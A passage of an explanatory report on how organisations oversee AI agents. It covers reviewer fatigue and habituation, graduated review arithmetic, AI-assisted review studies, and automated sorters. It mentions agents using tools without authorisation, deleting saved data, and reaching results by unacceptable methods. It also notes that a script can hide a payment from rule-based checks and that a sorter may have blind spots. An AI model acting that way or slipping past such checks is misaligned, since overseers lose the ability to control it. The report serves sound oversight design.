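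These results all come from simulation. Turan acknowledges that extra review lowers safety in the model because the simulated reviewer is assumed to tire, and proposes a study to measure how fast real people tire. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session blocked it less often than those who saw it early, which is consistent with the model. But most of the early group missed it too, so an employer with reviewers like these has to do more than reduce the number of prompts. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so employers can't use the model to decide how long breaks should be.

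### Habits that form over months

A habit of approving can build up over months, whereas tiredness may wear off overnight. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects over about seven months. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during this period, so reviewers were apparently not becoming more lenient in general.

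Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments the most. But a reviewer who finds less to criticise will approve more and comment less even if she reads every line. The agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. A company could test which explanation fits its own staff by planting errors of similar difficulty every few months and tracking how many they catch.

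A break may restore a tired reviewer, but it will do little for someone who has learned over months that the agent is usually right. To address this, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else look again when one person approves a long run of changes, though they tested neither idea.

Optimists expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas with an agent the user authorises steps in a plan already under way. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied did adapt, by approving more often, but an organisation can't assume that this is the adaptation it needs.

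### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to protect reviewers' attention and skill. Employers would enforce breaks, divide the review of long or high-stakes runs among several people, and rotate staff between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying work themselves, so a programmer who approves an agent's code would still write some of her own. Employers would choose reviewers who know the subject, stop rewarding them for how much they review, and keep them separate from anyone who gains from their approval. A reviewer might also have to record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.

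Mitchell and colleagues' paper argues for these measures without testing them. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of work.

| Measure | Nearest evidence | How far it supports the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Airport screeners detected fewer threats as a busy shift went on | Shows the problem but did not test the remedy on people reviewing agents |
| Practice without AI | Fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* were right 75 percent of the time at first and 83 percent in a later round | Suggests that practice helps, but some had practised with AI and the comparison was not randomised |
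| Assigned expertise | Advanced programmers caught more silent defects than beginners, but experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial | Mixed |
| Separating the reviewer from the gain | A repayment bonus made Chan's loan officers avoid the AI's reasons, and Gujarat's auditors became more honest after a reform that stopped plants from choosing and paying them | Strongest support, though Gujarat changed several things at once |
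| Recording one's own view first | In the heart-sound trial, people who answered first did no better | Against, in one small trial |

The best evidence is for having an independent colleague review the agent's work, but that colleague has to guess what the user meant by the task. An organisation could have the user review the plan, where knowing the intent matters most, and ask a colleague to approve payments, deletions and messages to customers.

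Some of the measures also conflict. If a hospital rotates its staff often, each reviewer learns less about the cases she checks. A small department may have only one person who knows the subject, and so nobody to rotate with. Practising without AI takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A manager under pressure to show savings will be tempted to cut the practice first, and the loss of skill may go unnoticed until somebody has to take over from the agent.

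Mitchell and colleagues would also monitor the reviewers. If a reviewer gets faster while her approval rate stays the same, or if she no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise, she may have stopped paying attention. A reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the records to judge staff performance. A reviewer who knows her employer times her can wait before clicking "approve". It is harder for her to pass a planted-error check without reading, provided she can't tell which errors are planted.

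### Time, authority and an agreed idea of failure

Careful review achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to decide, before they adopt an agent, what counts as an incident and who must hear about it. Besides leaks and intrusions, they include cases where an agent uses a tool without authorisation or reaches its result by an unacceptable method, as when one agent used a single fly to represent the whole group.

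Without such a definition, each reviewer applies her own. Turan had an AI play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people may disagree more or less than the simulated ones, but a company that has not set a definition can hardly blame a reviewer for judging an action differently from her manager.

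Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, make it repeat its work or contest a result before anyone relies on it. The people with these powers need training and paid time to use them. Reviewers often lack that time. One developer told Salerno and colleagues of almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver, and 42.1 percent of those surveyed sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information.

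Their third recommendation is to organise oversight at several levels. In a laboratory, for example, a scientist might be able to halt an agent's run, her team might agree on which plots to inspect and whom to tell about a problem, and the institution might keep the logs and audit them. The institution could then discover that a fault that looks trivial in one person's work affects twenty others.

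These recommendations rest on fieldwork and interviews, and Passi and Singh have not tested them. An organisation could test part of the arrangement with a drill, planting a serious fault in a harmless copy of the agent's work and timing how long an authorised person takes to stop the run. Summer Yue's rush to her computer was in effect an unplanned drill.

### Ten thousand actions a day

Even a rested reviewer with full authority can't read everything a busy agent does. Graduated review reserves her approval for actions that are risky, sensitive or impossible to undo, and relies on alerts and later checks for the rest. As the agent proves reliable, the organisation requires her approval less often. Singapore's guidance on AI agents lists four occasions for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. OpenAI designed its browsing agent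 Operator to ask before consequential actions, to require the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some risky tasks.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Two percent of the actions cannot be undone. The organisation has one person review all of these before they happen and a random 1 percent of the others afterwards.

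| What people review | Actions | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 333 |
| Actions that cannot be undone | 200 | 6.7 |
| Random 1 percent of the remaining 9,800 | 98 | 3.3 |
| The last two together | 298 | 9.9 |

Reviewing everything would take about 42 people eight hours each. Graduated review takes about ten hours, which four people could share at two and a half hours each. But if each person could review only 50 actions a day before tiring, the most favourable case in Turan's table, the organisation would need six people for graduated review.

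The sample misses most errors, because each error among the 9,800 actions has only a 1 percent chance of being in it. The chance of missing all of n errors is about 0.99ⁿ. Even with perfect checking, the organisation has only an even chance of catching at least one error if there are 69, and a 95 percent chance if there are about 300. If the reviewer recognises only 40 percent of the errors she sees, roughly the rate at which programmers caught and fixed silent defects, an even chance requires about 173 errors.

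A day without errors in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the agent is working well, but the evidence accumulates. An agent that makes the same mistake five times a day will have made it about 69 times after two weeks, so by then a perfect checker has an even chance of having seen it. Sampling is a reasonable way to find recurring mistakes that the organisation can still correct.

Actions that cannot be undone therefore need separate treatment, and an organisation has to think carefully about which ones they are. Many actions are reversible only for a while. A company can restore a deleted file until its backup expires, or correct an invoice before the customer has paid it. If reviewing a sample of actions is likely to take two weeks to reveal a mistake and backups last only one, a person needs to approve deletions in advance.

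It also takes longer than one might expect to show that the agent is reliable enough to need less oversight. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is wrong, an organisation needs to check about 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no errors. At 98 checks a day, that takes a month if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 40 percent, it takes about eleven weeks, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

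Graduated review fits what people seem willing to do, since developers pay more attention to rare questions with clear consequences. But the evidence for the whole arrangement comes from arithmetic and studies of its parts, so a company that adopts it should measure whether its reviewers catch more problems.

The arithmetic also holds only if one organisation can see the whole process. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents from different organisations will increasingly deal with each other, and that some of the resulting failures are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent might each take only permitted steps and still agree on a contract that neither company wanted, and each company's reviewers would see only half of the exchange.

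### Giving reviewers AI help

AI can also help a reviewer with the actions that do reach her, but the benefit depends on what it shows her. In the main experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity*, from Google DeepMind, an AI system fact-checked 1,918 sentences and was right about 87.7 percent of them. People then judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right about 60.5 percent of these, while a majority vote of several people was right about 71.3 percent. Using their votes for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

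As in the paper's bonus experiment, people over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and reasoning, but not when they saw only the evidence. The evidence helped the fact-checkers at first, but by a later round they had become more accurate on their own and it no longer improved their results. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were without help. An employer who tests a review tool once, on new staff, may therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

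A broader test was less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions that included long documents, expert knowledge and the detection of deception. Dividing the questions between them by confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9 percent for the AI alone to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did little to show which questions people should answer instead.

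On the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7 percent. But they improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. They were mostly adopting the AI's correct answers, but an overseer needs to catch the wrong ones. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with some research and reading tasks but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts described what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

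Neither experiment asked people to follow an agent through a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that did, each with 12 people and an agent that operates a web browser. One task in the first study was to ask the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could read the agent's plan and every step, look at screenshots and take over the browser, but 10 of the 12 attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer.

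The researchers then tried shorter displays. A flowchart of the agent's steps gave the worst results. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable, and a summary of the process encouraged this because it hid how badly the agent had carried out a step. A list of the task's requirements worked better, so the final design showed what the user had asked for and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with this design, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

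With only 12 people in each study, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Saving time is also useful, because a reviewer who needs one minute instead of two can check a sample twice as large. But her employer should not treat her greater confidence as evidence that the tool works.

### Trusting the machine that sorts

If a machine decides which actions a person sees, the organisation has to trust its choices, and there are good reasons not to. On Turan's difficult set of actions, the AI could catch every dangerous action only by also referring nearly all the safe ones to a person. Xu and colleagues' model was often confidently wrong, so sorting by its confidence would have left many of its mistakes unreviewed.

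*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of sorting on records of real programming sessions in which the user eventually objected to a coding agent's decision, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. The researchers cut off each record before the objection and asked eight AI models to identify the decision the user should check. The best model scored only about 0.5 out of 1. Most models did somewhat better when the researchers first grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, with links to the original evidence. The test includes only decisions that users noticed and disliked, so it can't show how well the models would find problems that everyone missed.

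An organisation can rely less on the sorter's judgement by sorting some actions with fixed rules, such as requiring approval for every payment and every message to a customer, however safe an AI rates it. This works best if the agent can pay or send messages only through a tool that enforces the rule, because a general-purpose script can hide a payment or a message. The random sample is a check on the remaining actions. The sorter has no influence over which actions are in the sample, so reviewers can use the errors they find there to estimate how many the sorter is letting through.

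An organisation that reviewed everything would still have to trust people reading their three-hundredth request of the day, and Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than the machine did. A sorter is also easier to test than a person, who would tire or become suspicious if given the thousands of known mistakes that an engineer can run through a sorter overnight.

This reply is convincing for common mistakes but much less so for rare ones. A 1 percent sample will almost certainly miss a single disastrous action that the sorter wrongly passes. Tests with known mistakes won't reveal a weakness that nobody thought to include, and an attacker may look for one. If the sorter and the agent use similar models, they may also share blind spots. The organisation should not rely on the sorter or a tired reviewer to stop an action such as erasing the only copy of a customer database.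 It can instead refuse the agent permission to take that action.
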